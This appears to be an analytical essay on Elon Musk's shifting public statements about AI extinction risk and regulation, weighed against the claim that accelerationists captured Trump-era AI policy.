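# Elon Musk between AI extinction warnings and Trump-era deregulation

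## The claim that accelerationists captured the right, and why Musk matters to it

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has warned since at least 2014 that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and has asked governments to regulate it. In 2024 he became the largest donor to the coalition that returned Donald Trump to the presidency, and in early 2025 he worked in Trump's government while it was undoing the previous administration's AI policy. Over the same years he built xAI, which makes the Grok models and is racing other companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

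A common account of recent American politics, here called the capture claim, holds that people who want AI built as fast as possible took over the right's AI policy. Musk complicates this account because he was near the center of the coalition it describes and is that coalition's best-known member to have said that AI might kill everyone. Whether he weakens or supports the claim depends on which version is meant, since people who make it often mean different things.

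### From philosophy to slogan

Accelerationism started as a philosophical idea about capitalism among French thinkers of the 1970s and a circle around the philosopher Nick Land at the University of Warwick. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes its core idea as the belief that the only way out of the problems of capitalism and technology is to intensify the forces at work. In arguments about AI policy, the word now usually means the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that regulating it does more harm than good.

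The plainer meaning comes in large part from effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), which began on Twitter. A user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some replies to the announcement were approving, while others asked what e/acc was. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about human extinction from AI.

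The founders' argument starts from thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff holds that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, that life comes out of this tendency, and that evolution, intelligence and capitalism are further cases of it. In this view, a market is a kind of distributed intelligence that learns what a new technology is good for because many firms try many things. Regulators cannot do as well because they steer a chaotic system with crude models, and every rule reduces the variety that the system learns from. He concludes that governments should leave AI to the market and ignore the "AGI alarmists" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth). It also doesn't matter much if the minds that spread to the stars are machines, because e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological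 substrate".

The step from physics to policy is weak. A commenter under the text asked readers to imagine a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. Even if the universe favors some outcome, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help it along.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reached the same conclusion but relied less on physics. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and said he believed in it. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and he called the deaths that would result from slowing it down "a form of murder". He gave no weight to deaths that AI itself might cause. He listed "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's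 survival, among the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology, along with "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". At the end he named Beff Jezos and Nick Land among the patron saints of techno-optimism.

In October 2023, when accelerationism was not yet aligned with a political party, Andreessen also wrote that techno-optimism was not a political philosophy and that its adherents could be on the left or the right.

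### How the tech right came to Trump

A year later it more or less did. The "tech right" is the set of investors, founders and officials from the technology industry who joined Trump's coalition around 2024. AI was only one of their reasons. Andreessen said on a podcast in December 2024 that under Joe Biden's policy AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-watchdog site, later used the remark against Biden's former officials. It is one investor's account of what officials intended, given after his side had won. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki cites New York Times reporting for another motive, Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024 on an occasion unrelated to AI, about half an hour after a gunman wounded the candidate at a rally.

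The industry's leaders also disagreed about the technology. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analyzed 14 texts that AI leaders published between 2017 and 2025 and found a broad range of views, which grew more polarized after the launch of ChatGPT. Joining the coalition was therefore weak evidence of what someone thought about AI risk. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recall that after the election people wondered whether Trump would take the advice of accelerationists like Andreessen or of more cautious supporters like Musk.

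On paper, at least, Trump quickly chose deregulation. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's order on AI safety. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told officials to review everything agencies had done under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance. It also told them to write an AI Action Plan, which Trump launched in July. House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025), but Congress as a whole rejected the idea (*Regulating AI*, 2026). In December Trump acted against state laws on his own authority. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set up a task force to sue states, threatened some of their broadband money and called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

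### Three versions of the claim

Commentators disagree about whether all this amounts to capture. Ehrett's *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (2026) puts Big Tech "in the driver's seat" of the coalition, while 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the accelerationists defeated themselves. Splitting the claim into parts resolves some of the disagreement.

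The narrowest version of the claim is that accelerationists got the White House jobs responsible for AI policy, and for 2025 the evidence is good. David Sacks, an investor and a host of the technology podcast *All-In*, became Trump's AI and crypto czar. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz investor, became a senior policy adviser. Fortune (2025) credited the two with producing the Action Plan. Another Fortune (2025) writer, who attended the signing event, called the day a "victory lap" for the accelerationists.

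Reports from 2026 differed on how much influence the accelerationists still had. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described their influence as declining. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June Sacks had stepped back from daily work, Krishnan was preparing to leave, and influence was moving to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. But *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) found that in September Sacks was co-chairing the president's science council, whose members included Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and had direct access to Trump. A White House spokesman replied that Trump has always listened to "a variety of opinions". Job titles can therefore overstate or understate an adviser's influence. Stronger evidence against this version of the claim would be a series of decisions in which officials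 with other views prevailed over the accelerationist advisers.

The second version of the claim is that policy followed the accelerationists' wishes. Most of the deregulation is weak evidence for this, because Republican administrations like cutting rules, and Trump would probably have scrapped his predecessor's AI order even without the e/acc movement. Cases where accelerationists and another part of the coalition wanted different things are better evidence. One was the ban on state AI laws, where the accelerationists lost in Congress. They got much of the ban back in the December order, but the legislation that Trump asked his advisers to draft was to leave state child-safety laws alone, which looks like a concession to social conservatives.

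Pre-release review is the hardest case to judge. It means that someone outside the company tests a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time) before the public gets it. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider a 90-day review. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the government instead asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Companies may decline, and officials cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). This outcome suggests that accelerationists had only partly captured the White House, since it kept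 a review but cut the period by two thirds after Sacks objected.

The last and most ambitious version of the claim is that Republican voters and politicians came to agree with the accelerationists. Some politicians talk as if they do. Vice President JD Vance told an audience in July 2025 that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders", according to Fortune, and in September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "hoax". Ritchie and colleagues quote Kara Frederick, a former Heritage Foundation official who went to work for Trump, as saying that the term "AI safety" is "radioactive" in some very conservative circles. But Frederick added that the "Wild West" had not worked out in other areas of technology.

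Support for this version would come from polls in which Republicans ask for faster AI and fewer rules, or primaries in which that position wins votes. The November 2026 midterms offered little such evidence. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) puts the tech right and "MAGA populists" in separate camps. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates), had $50 million from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, and it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Neither result is clear evidence, because Democrats had a wave year, as Gage notes, and a person can vote against a data center over electricity bills without having an opinion on superintelligence.

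Some of the three versions could be true while others are false. Accelerationists might hold the jobs and get most of the policy while Republican voters move away from them. In that case, they would have captured one administration but not the wider right.

### Two readings of Musk

Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024), published two weeks after Trump's victory, described Musk as having "two very different personas" on AI regulation. One feared runaway superintelligence and wanted government controls. The other opposed "woke" AI and had built xAI around dropping guardrails on speech. Max Tegmark, the AI researcher who leads the Future of Life Institute, hoped the first would argue for strict controls among Trump's advisers, while anti-"woke" activists saw the second as an ally. The two concerns conflict in practice because the filters that stop a chatbot from helping to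 build a nuclear weapon look a lot like what Musk denounces as censorship. Trump's January 2025 order called in its opening paragraph for AI "free from ideological bias", the second concern, but did not mention catastrophic risk.

Musk is a counterexample to the capture claim only if he changed a decision, or at least fought hard enough to put one in doubt. The claim is about who won, so it allows for dissenters on the tech right. One could argue that if the coalition's biggest donor feared AI, it cannot simply have been an accelerationist project, and as late as April 2025 UnHerd (2025) asked in a photo caption whether Musk was "a moderating influence". But if he argued for caution and lost, his dissent is not evidence against the claim. If he also had more money and better access than almost anyone else, his defeat supports it.

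On the other reading, Musk confirms the claim because he ended up serving acceleration despite his fears. His money helped elect the administration that dismantled Biden's rules, and his company became another competitor in the AI race. When SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch was that the industry was close to AGI or superintelligence, according to *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026). A charitable version of this reading is that Musk was sincere but gave way to competition and party loyalty, while a harsher one is that his fears had little influence on his actions from the start. In 2024, Axios had already suggested that his stance might become "less a matter of philosophy than of self-interest".

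The second reading can fit anything Musk does. If he warns about AI, the warning counts as cover, and if he keeps quiet, the silence counts as surrender. So it helps to decide beforehand what evidence would distinguish the readings.

The most useful evidence is advocacy that went against Musk's own interests, such as asking for rules that would have bound xAI along with its rivals. It also matters whether he raised AI risk with Trump when he had leverage, before he donated or while he worked in the government, and whether any order became stricter as a result. Warnings that get louder when xAI is behind and fade when it catches up suggest a commercial motive, while steady ones suggest conviction. A company whose owner takes extinction seriously also ought to test its models and hold back releases at least as carefully as its competitors do. Musk remains a counterexample if he gave something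 up for caution and changed something by doing so. If he stayed silent when he had the most leverage and xAI was no more careful than its competitors, that would favor the other reading.

AI may have had little to do with why Musk joined Trump or with what he did for him, which would undercut both views. His presence would then be weak evidence about AI policy.

### Musk and AI, 2014 to 2026

- **2014:** Tells students at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon".
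- **2015:** Co-founds OpenAI as a nonprofit and provides its initial cash.
- **March 2023:** Signs the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a halt of at least six months on training systems stronger than GPT-4.
- **July 2023:** Announces xAI.
- **July 2024:** Endorses Trump.
- **August 2024:** Supports SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety plans from developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it the next month.
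- **November 2024:** Trump wins. Musk is the election's largest donor.
- **January to May 2025:** Leads the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body.
- **February 2026:** SpaceX buys xAI, and in July renames it SpaceXAI.
- **June 2026:** SpaceX sells shares to the public.
- **October 2026:** Says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI.
- **November 2026:** Is the largest individual donor of the midterms, with more than $474 million for Republicans.

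The entries measure different things. Musk gives up little by talking about extinction, so his words show what he wants people to think he believes, and perhaps what he does believe. His donations show his priorities, but a donation to a party supports its whole platform, and nobody can tell which part of it the donor wanted. His government role shows what he did with power, though DOGE was not an AI job. xAI's conduct shows what he gives up under competition, but even that is ambiguous, since a man who sincerely fears AI might race to build it because he trusts his rivals less than himself.

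## What Musk has said in public about AI risk and regulation

Musk has talked about AI in public for twelve years. For most of that time, he thought it was very dangerous and wanted governments to control it. In 2026 he still called it dangerous, but he had largely stopped asking governments to act first, so readers can no longer infer his policy views from his warnings.

### How dangerous he says AI is

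In August 2014 Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, at MIT, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, referring to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water. Twelve years later, Afifi-Sabet (2026) presented the remark as a quote of the day in *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*.

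Musk made the same argument in private, at least according to Walter Isaacson's biography, which Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* retells. He told Larry Page, then head of Google, that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence, and called Musk a "specist" for minding. "Well yes, I am pro-human," Musk answered. Page's position is close to the one e/acc later took, so Musk rejected one of the movement's main premises years before it existed. The story flatters Musk, and Isaacson wrote the book with his cooperation.

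Musk's early estimate of the risk from AI was much gloomier than the 10 to 20 percent he is now known for. Neil Strauss's November 2017 profile in Rolling Stone quoted him telling staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that efforts to make AI safe had perhaps a "five to 10 percent chance of success". In March 2024 he told a conference that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. At an investment summit in Riyadh that October, a week before the presidential election, he said that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a chance, perhaps 10 to 20 percent, "that it goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported for Fortune. He gave similar odds on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 and on Senator Ted Cruz's soon after, while he was working in Trump's government.

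Whether Musk still holds to that range is less clear than the headlines suggest. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him of it and asked if he had changed his view. He answered that there is still risk and that "it's not zero", according to the transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). When she asked again, this time naming the figure, he replied that in the long run we are all dead, that the universe will end as a thin gray soup, and that "it really is all about the journey". CEOInterviews.AI carries a transcript of a shorter cut, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), with a summary that says Musk "maintained" a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction. That summary is wrong, because only Minton Beddoes stated the figure.

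The most recent figure attributed to Musk dates from September 2026. *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), from the Russian news site Life.ru, reports that he told the Chinese state broadcaster China Media Group that a good outcome was about 90 percent likely and a bad one about 10 percent. The wording deserves little weight because this is a Russian report of a Chinese interview. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) also repeated the 10 to 20 percent range that month, but this was Cruz's account of what Musk had told him.

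Since then Musk has not given a numerical estimate of the risk. In October he told Isaacson on the podcast *The Builders* that there was some chance of AI threatening humanity's existence and that he could do nothing to stop it, according to Колиниченко (2026), in *Маск*, for the Russian state outlet Vesti. On December 1 he told the American magazine Tablet that the probability of a superintelligence getting out of control and destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, according to *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), from the Chinese site Guancha (观察者网). He has also joked about the threat. When asked about it at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, the conference of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, he said that we are all going to die anyway, according to *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026), from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber.

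These figures are estimates for which Musk has never published a model, and he took the best-known one from Hinton. The outcome he describes also changes, from "annihilation" in one interview to "goes bad" in the next. If AI went badly wrong but most people survived, that would count toward the second and not the first. The time span varies too, and is sometimes missing. The September figure is at the bottom of the old range, so it isn't good evidence that he has become less worried, and "not zero" is compatible with almost any level of risk.

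Musk's idea of a bad outcome has changed more than the odds he gives. In the pentagram story, the disaster happens because the man loses control. About ten years ago, Musk said on a podcast that he was most terrified of AI that rapidly improves itself, which would leave people as pet Labradors at best. When Minton Beddoes reminded him of this in July, he said, "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures." He now expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and thinks it unlikely that humans will be in charge in ten, for the same reason that chimpanzees aren't in charge of us. He thinks AI will probably treat people well if its makers build it to seek the truth and to be curious. Apparently, he no longer counts living like a well-kept pet as a bad outcome. If so, the same 10 or 20 percent now covers a smaller set of disasters, and he has become a good deal more relaxed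 about AI than a reader would gather from the odds alone.

### The early calls for a regulator

At MIT in 2014, Musk said there should be some oversight of AI, perhaps both national and international. He made his fullest case for regulation in July 2017, in a talk to US state governors at the National Governors Association. He told them AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", unlike car crashes or faulty drugs, which harm some people but not society as a whole. Governments normally regulate an industry after things have gone wrong and the public has complained for years. Musk accepted that approach for other technologies, but he feared the first AI disaster might be impossible to recover from, so he saw AI as a rare case where rules should be written in advance.

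Musk wanted a federal agency that would first find out what companies were doing and then write rules. The rules had to bind every company at once, because shareholders of a company that slowed down alone would ask why its competitor was going faster.

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear Musk ask for regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that a regulatory agency's first job would be to find out. His reply addresses Ducey's point, but not the worry that an agency, once created, will always find something to regulate.

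When Musk called for an AI agency, he co-chaired OpenAI, then a nonprofit, so the agency would have regulated his own laboratory. He kept asking for one. After a closed Senate meeting in September 2023, he told reporters that the industry needed a "referee", and Fox Business reported that he expected an AI agency to exist eventually.

### The pause letter

By then Musk had signed a stronger statement, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to it quickly. The letter cited as the reason for the pause an "out-of-control race"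 to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

The signers wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. They did not want AI research as a whole to stop. They asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", an outcome Musk now describes as likely.

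Musk had old ties to the institute that sponsored the letter. In January 2015 he gave it $10 million for research grants on AI safety, and he served as one of its outside advisers. When the letter came out, Reuters reported, citing the European Union's transparency register, that the Musk Foundation was the institute's main funder. That was a dated guide to the institute's independence, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The letter was also not obviously Musk's project, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most eminent researchers, signed it too. Musk now plays it down. He told Minton Beddoes that he was "just one of many signatures" among some 500 people, although more than 30,000 eventually signed.

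No lab paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that his company was not then training GPT-5. But governments became more active over the following months. Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, which Musk attended, and Biden signed the order that Trump later revoked. The letter probably helped make the subject respectable, but ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas, and nobody can separate the two effects.

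### SB 1047 and the post of August 2024

Unlike the letter, which was only a request, SB 1047 would have been legally binding, though on far fewer developers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The final version covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of such models. No company had then announced a model that large, and university laboratories and ordinary start-ups would have fallen far below the threshold.

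Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", which meant mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and harms of similar gravity. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year, developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, and whistleblowing employees would have had legal protection. California's attorney general could have sued violators.

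OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Critics who favor open models, which anyone can download and change, feared that developers would be held responsible for what strangers did with their work. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, so the split did not follow party lines. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

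Musk came out in support of the bill on August 26, 2024, two days before the decisive vote in the state assembly. He wrote on X that it was a "tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should "probably" pass it. He added that he had favored regulating AI for over 20 years, just as governments regulate any product that may endanger the public. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

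### Did he want to slow his rivals?

Critics often say Musk backed both measures because they would have held back companies that were ahead of him. This is fairly persuasive about the letter, which set its limit at GPT-4, the best model from OpenAI, a company he had co-founded, left and fallen out with. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada earlier that month, and it had no model yet. Its first Grok model came out in November 2023 and was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own figures. A six-month freeze starting in March would not have held xAI back and would have given it half a year to catch up. But Musk had been saying much the same since 2014, long before he had a rival AI company to protect. The letter fitted both his beliefs and his interests, so his signing it doesn't show which motivated him.

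SB 1047 would soon have applied to Musk's own company, xAI. In July 2024 he announced that xAI had begun training on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format normally used for training, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, the whole cluster would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. At two dollars an hour per chip, that month would cost about $140 million, which is also above the bill's cost threshold.

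Safety plans, audits and testing staff cost about the same for a small developer as for a big one, so they burden a young company more than Google. A company that is behind may still welcome a rule that delays the leaders, even if the rule binds everyone. But a likelier ulterior motive is that Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI opposed the bill. He may also have guessed that Newsom would veto it, so his support would have no consequences for him.

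Even so, the post is the best evidence in his public statements that he meant what he said about regulation. It set him against Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in xAI that spring and whose founders had endorsed Trump in the same month he did. This was the one bill that forced the tech right to choose, and Musk, later the coalition's biggest donor, opposed its leading accelerationists. But the evidence is limited, because he wrote only one hedged post and the bill failed.

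### Letting rivals check each other

Musk's main proposal of 2026 gives government a much smaller role. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had just suggested that the US government set up a body through which the industry would test its own models. Musk said in the July interview that he had talked to Hassabis for a few hours before that proposal came out and had recommended something quicker. Under Musk's plan, the leading labs would hold a call every week or two about safety and security. Before releasing a model far beyond what already existed, a lab would give the others a week or two to test it over the internet, without handing over the model itself. The Chinese labs would take part too, according to The Economist's own write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. If the testers found a serious danger and the developer did nothing about it, they would tell Washington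 or Beijing, which could then limit the release.

Musk said that officials who don't build frontier models can't easily judge whether one is safe, but that competitors can. He said competitors also "have an incentive to keep the others honest" because each would enjoy pointing out a flaw in another's product. He compared having companies check each other to film ratings, which the American film industry runs itself. He said this had in effect already happened once, and that Amazon, rather than any official, had noticed the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos and called the White House.

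A rival that gains from finding real flaws also gains from exaggerating small ones, since every week of delay is worth money. The five companies might also go easy on one another, because they will all need each other's approval again next month. In the film industry, the Motion Picture Association recruits parents to rate films instead of having studios rate each other's. Amazon's position is awkward because it is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest investors. When a developer denies that its model is dangerous, the question goes to officials who Musk says lack the knowledge to answer it.

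The plan would also suit a company that is behind. Musk said in the interview that Anthropic was the current leader, so xAI would have had an early look at better models than its own and some power to delay them. Minton Beddoes asked him whether Altman would expect him to steal ideas, and Musk answered that he only had testing in mind. He could have addressed the suspicion by offering xAI's next model for review first, which requires nobody else's agreement, but he didn't do so in that exchange. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, points out that xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats. Joining would have been an easy first step, although even its members don't show each other unreleased models.

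Personal trust is another difficulty. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) reports that in February Musk was "going hard after" Amanda Askell of Anthropic. By July he was saying that nobody he had met at the company had set off his "evil detector". He still distrusted Altman but said "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

The proposal had some substance. Asked about the government's use of export controls to hold back Mythos, Musk said officials "should have that power". In that respect he went further than Trump's voluntary June order. He thought the checks should start immediately and said six months was a long time to wait. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) reported in October that he had again proposed checks between rival labs before release, this time on Isaacson's podcast.

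### "Default legal"

Six weeks after the Economist interview, on September 1, Musk spoke by video to technology ministers of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) describes the American hosts pressing other members to avoid new rules for AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would urge members not to set up new oversight bodies.

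In a speech that suited the hosts, Musk argued that new technology should be "default legal" and not "default illegal". The quoted words come from *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a summary of the video posted to the conservative forum Free Republic. News reports agree on the substance. *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean site iNews24 that drew on the news agencies AFP and Reuters, reports that Musk criticized the European Union's rules and said governments should allow new technologies in principle and regulate them if problems appear. It also reports that he wanted lower regulatory barriers so that AI could add the 20 to 30 percent to the world economy that he thought possible, and that he warned an electricity shortage could give China the lead in AI.

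Musk also argued that heavy regulation is unfair to start-ups. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the speech, reports that he compared them to saplings in a forest of big trees. Large companies can lobby heads of government directly and start-ups can't, so the rules tend to protect companies that are already large. It's a reasonable point, and economists have made it about many industries, though Musk himself headed a company worth more than a trillion dollars when he made it. The point has less force against a law like SB 1047, which would have exempted small start-ups by covering only developers that spent over $100 million on a single model.

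Musk had already accepted in 2017 that governments usually regulate after the fact, but he had asked the governors to make an exception for AI because a first disaster might be the last. In these accounts of the G20 speech, he does not repeat that request, although AI was the meeting's main subject.

The July plan and the September speech are more consistent than they first appear, because both let a developer go ahead unless someone else shows that there is a problem. The pause letter and SB 1047 put the burden on the developer to show that a system was safe enough before training or releasing it. This shift in the burden of proof is the largest change in Musk's position on regulation, and most of the disagreement between accelerationists and their opponents on AI policy is also about who should bear that burden.

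### What his words can show about belief

Over twelve years, Musk has told students, governors, Saudi financiers, a Republican senator and a Chinese state broadcaster that AI might go catastrophically wrong. These audiences wanted different things from him, and few wanted to hear this warning, so his consistency is some evidence that he believes it. It isn't conclusive, because warning that a technology might end the world can also advertise its power, and Musk was raising billions for xAI when he gave the warning in Riyadh.

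Musk's more cheerful tone in 2026 is harder to interpret. The Economist remarked that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", and SpaceX had sold shares to the public the month before. *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Musk gave another reason on Isaacson's podcast. He argued that an AI trained on endless stories about machines destroying humanity might absorb their hostility, so people in technology ought to describe a future worth having. If he believes this, he has a reason to sound hopeful whatever he expects, so his tone is poor evidence of his private views.

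He also usually justifies building AI himself by saying that nobody can stop it, so he may as well take part. In July he went further and said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", though in September he supported a slowdown. Believing that AI can't be stopped can explain why someone afraid of it would say nothing about regulation, but not why he would tell the G20's ministers to regulate less, since someone who thinks the race is unstoppable has no need to remove rules that might slow it.

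The simplest commercial explanation, that Musk called for restraint only when xAI was behind, also fits the evidence poorly. In July 2026 Anthropic was ahead by his own account, yet he wanted less from government than he had in 2024. Something other than xAI's place in the race must have changed his mind, or at least what he was willing to say. Between the post about SB 1047 and the Economist interview, he had helped elect a president, worked for him, and taken public a company that depends on AI. Any of these could explain the change, as could an honest change of opinion.

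## Why Musk says he builds what he warns about

Musk usually justifies xAI by describing what would happen without it. He has made this case in pieces, in interviews, in court and to his own employees. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is coming whatever Musk does.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape what it values.
3. The other people likely to build it don't deserve that power.
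4. Musk knows how to make a safer one, by making it seek the truth.
5. So he should build it before they do.

If the premises are true, someone can fear AI and race to build it without being a hypocrite. He would also run his company much as an accelerationist would, so his fear alone isn't evidence against the capture claim.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Musk now justifies competing with Altman using much the same inevitability argument that Altman made to him before OpenAI existed. On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange opens the *OpenAI Email Archives (from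 Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Musk's argument combines two claims. The first, that AI would arrive even if he stayed out, is almost certainly true. The second is that nobody could stop it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept the first claim but reject the second. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They describe developers like Musk as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each keeps going because the others would, even if all of them might prefer that everyone stop.

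They propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Musk's 2024 Memphis cluster would pass that limit in about seven hours. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

Musk may well be right that no treaty is coming, but unlike most people, he has some influence over the political will for one. He is the biggest donor to the governing party in the United States, and he builds cars in China. He also helped create the race he calls unstoppable. By his own testimony, OpenAI exists because of his quarrel with Larry Page, and OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the competition that xAI joined in 2023.

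Musk has another reason for building AI that doesn't depend on these premises. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that when he launched the Grok 4 model, he said AI would most likely turn out well, but that even if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

### What being first would gain him

In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, and Musk called in to a Cursor staff meeting. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that he told them SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. Gizmodo's *Not 'Used to Losing'*, which summarized that report, said he also told them that AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before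 other companies did. The account comes from five people The Information didn't name, and the wording is the reporters', so it isn't a reliable guide to his exact words.

Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asked why it matters who builds AI first if people will lose control of it in any case. He compared Musk to someone who expects nuclear war whatever happens and concludes that he should build the biggest bomb.

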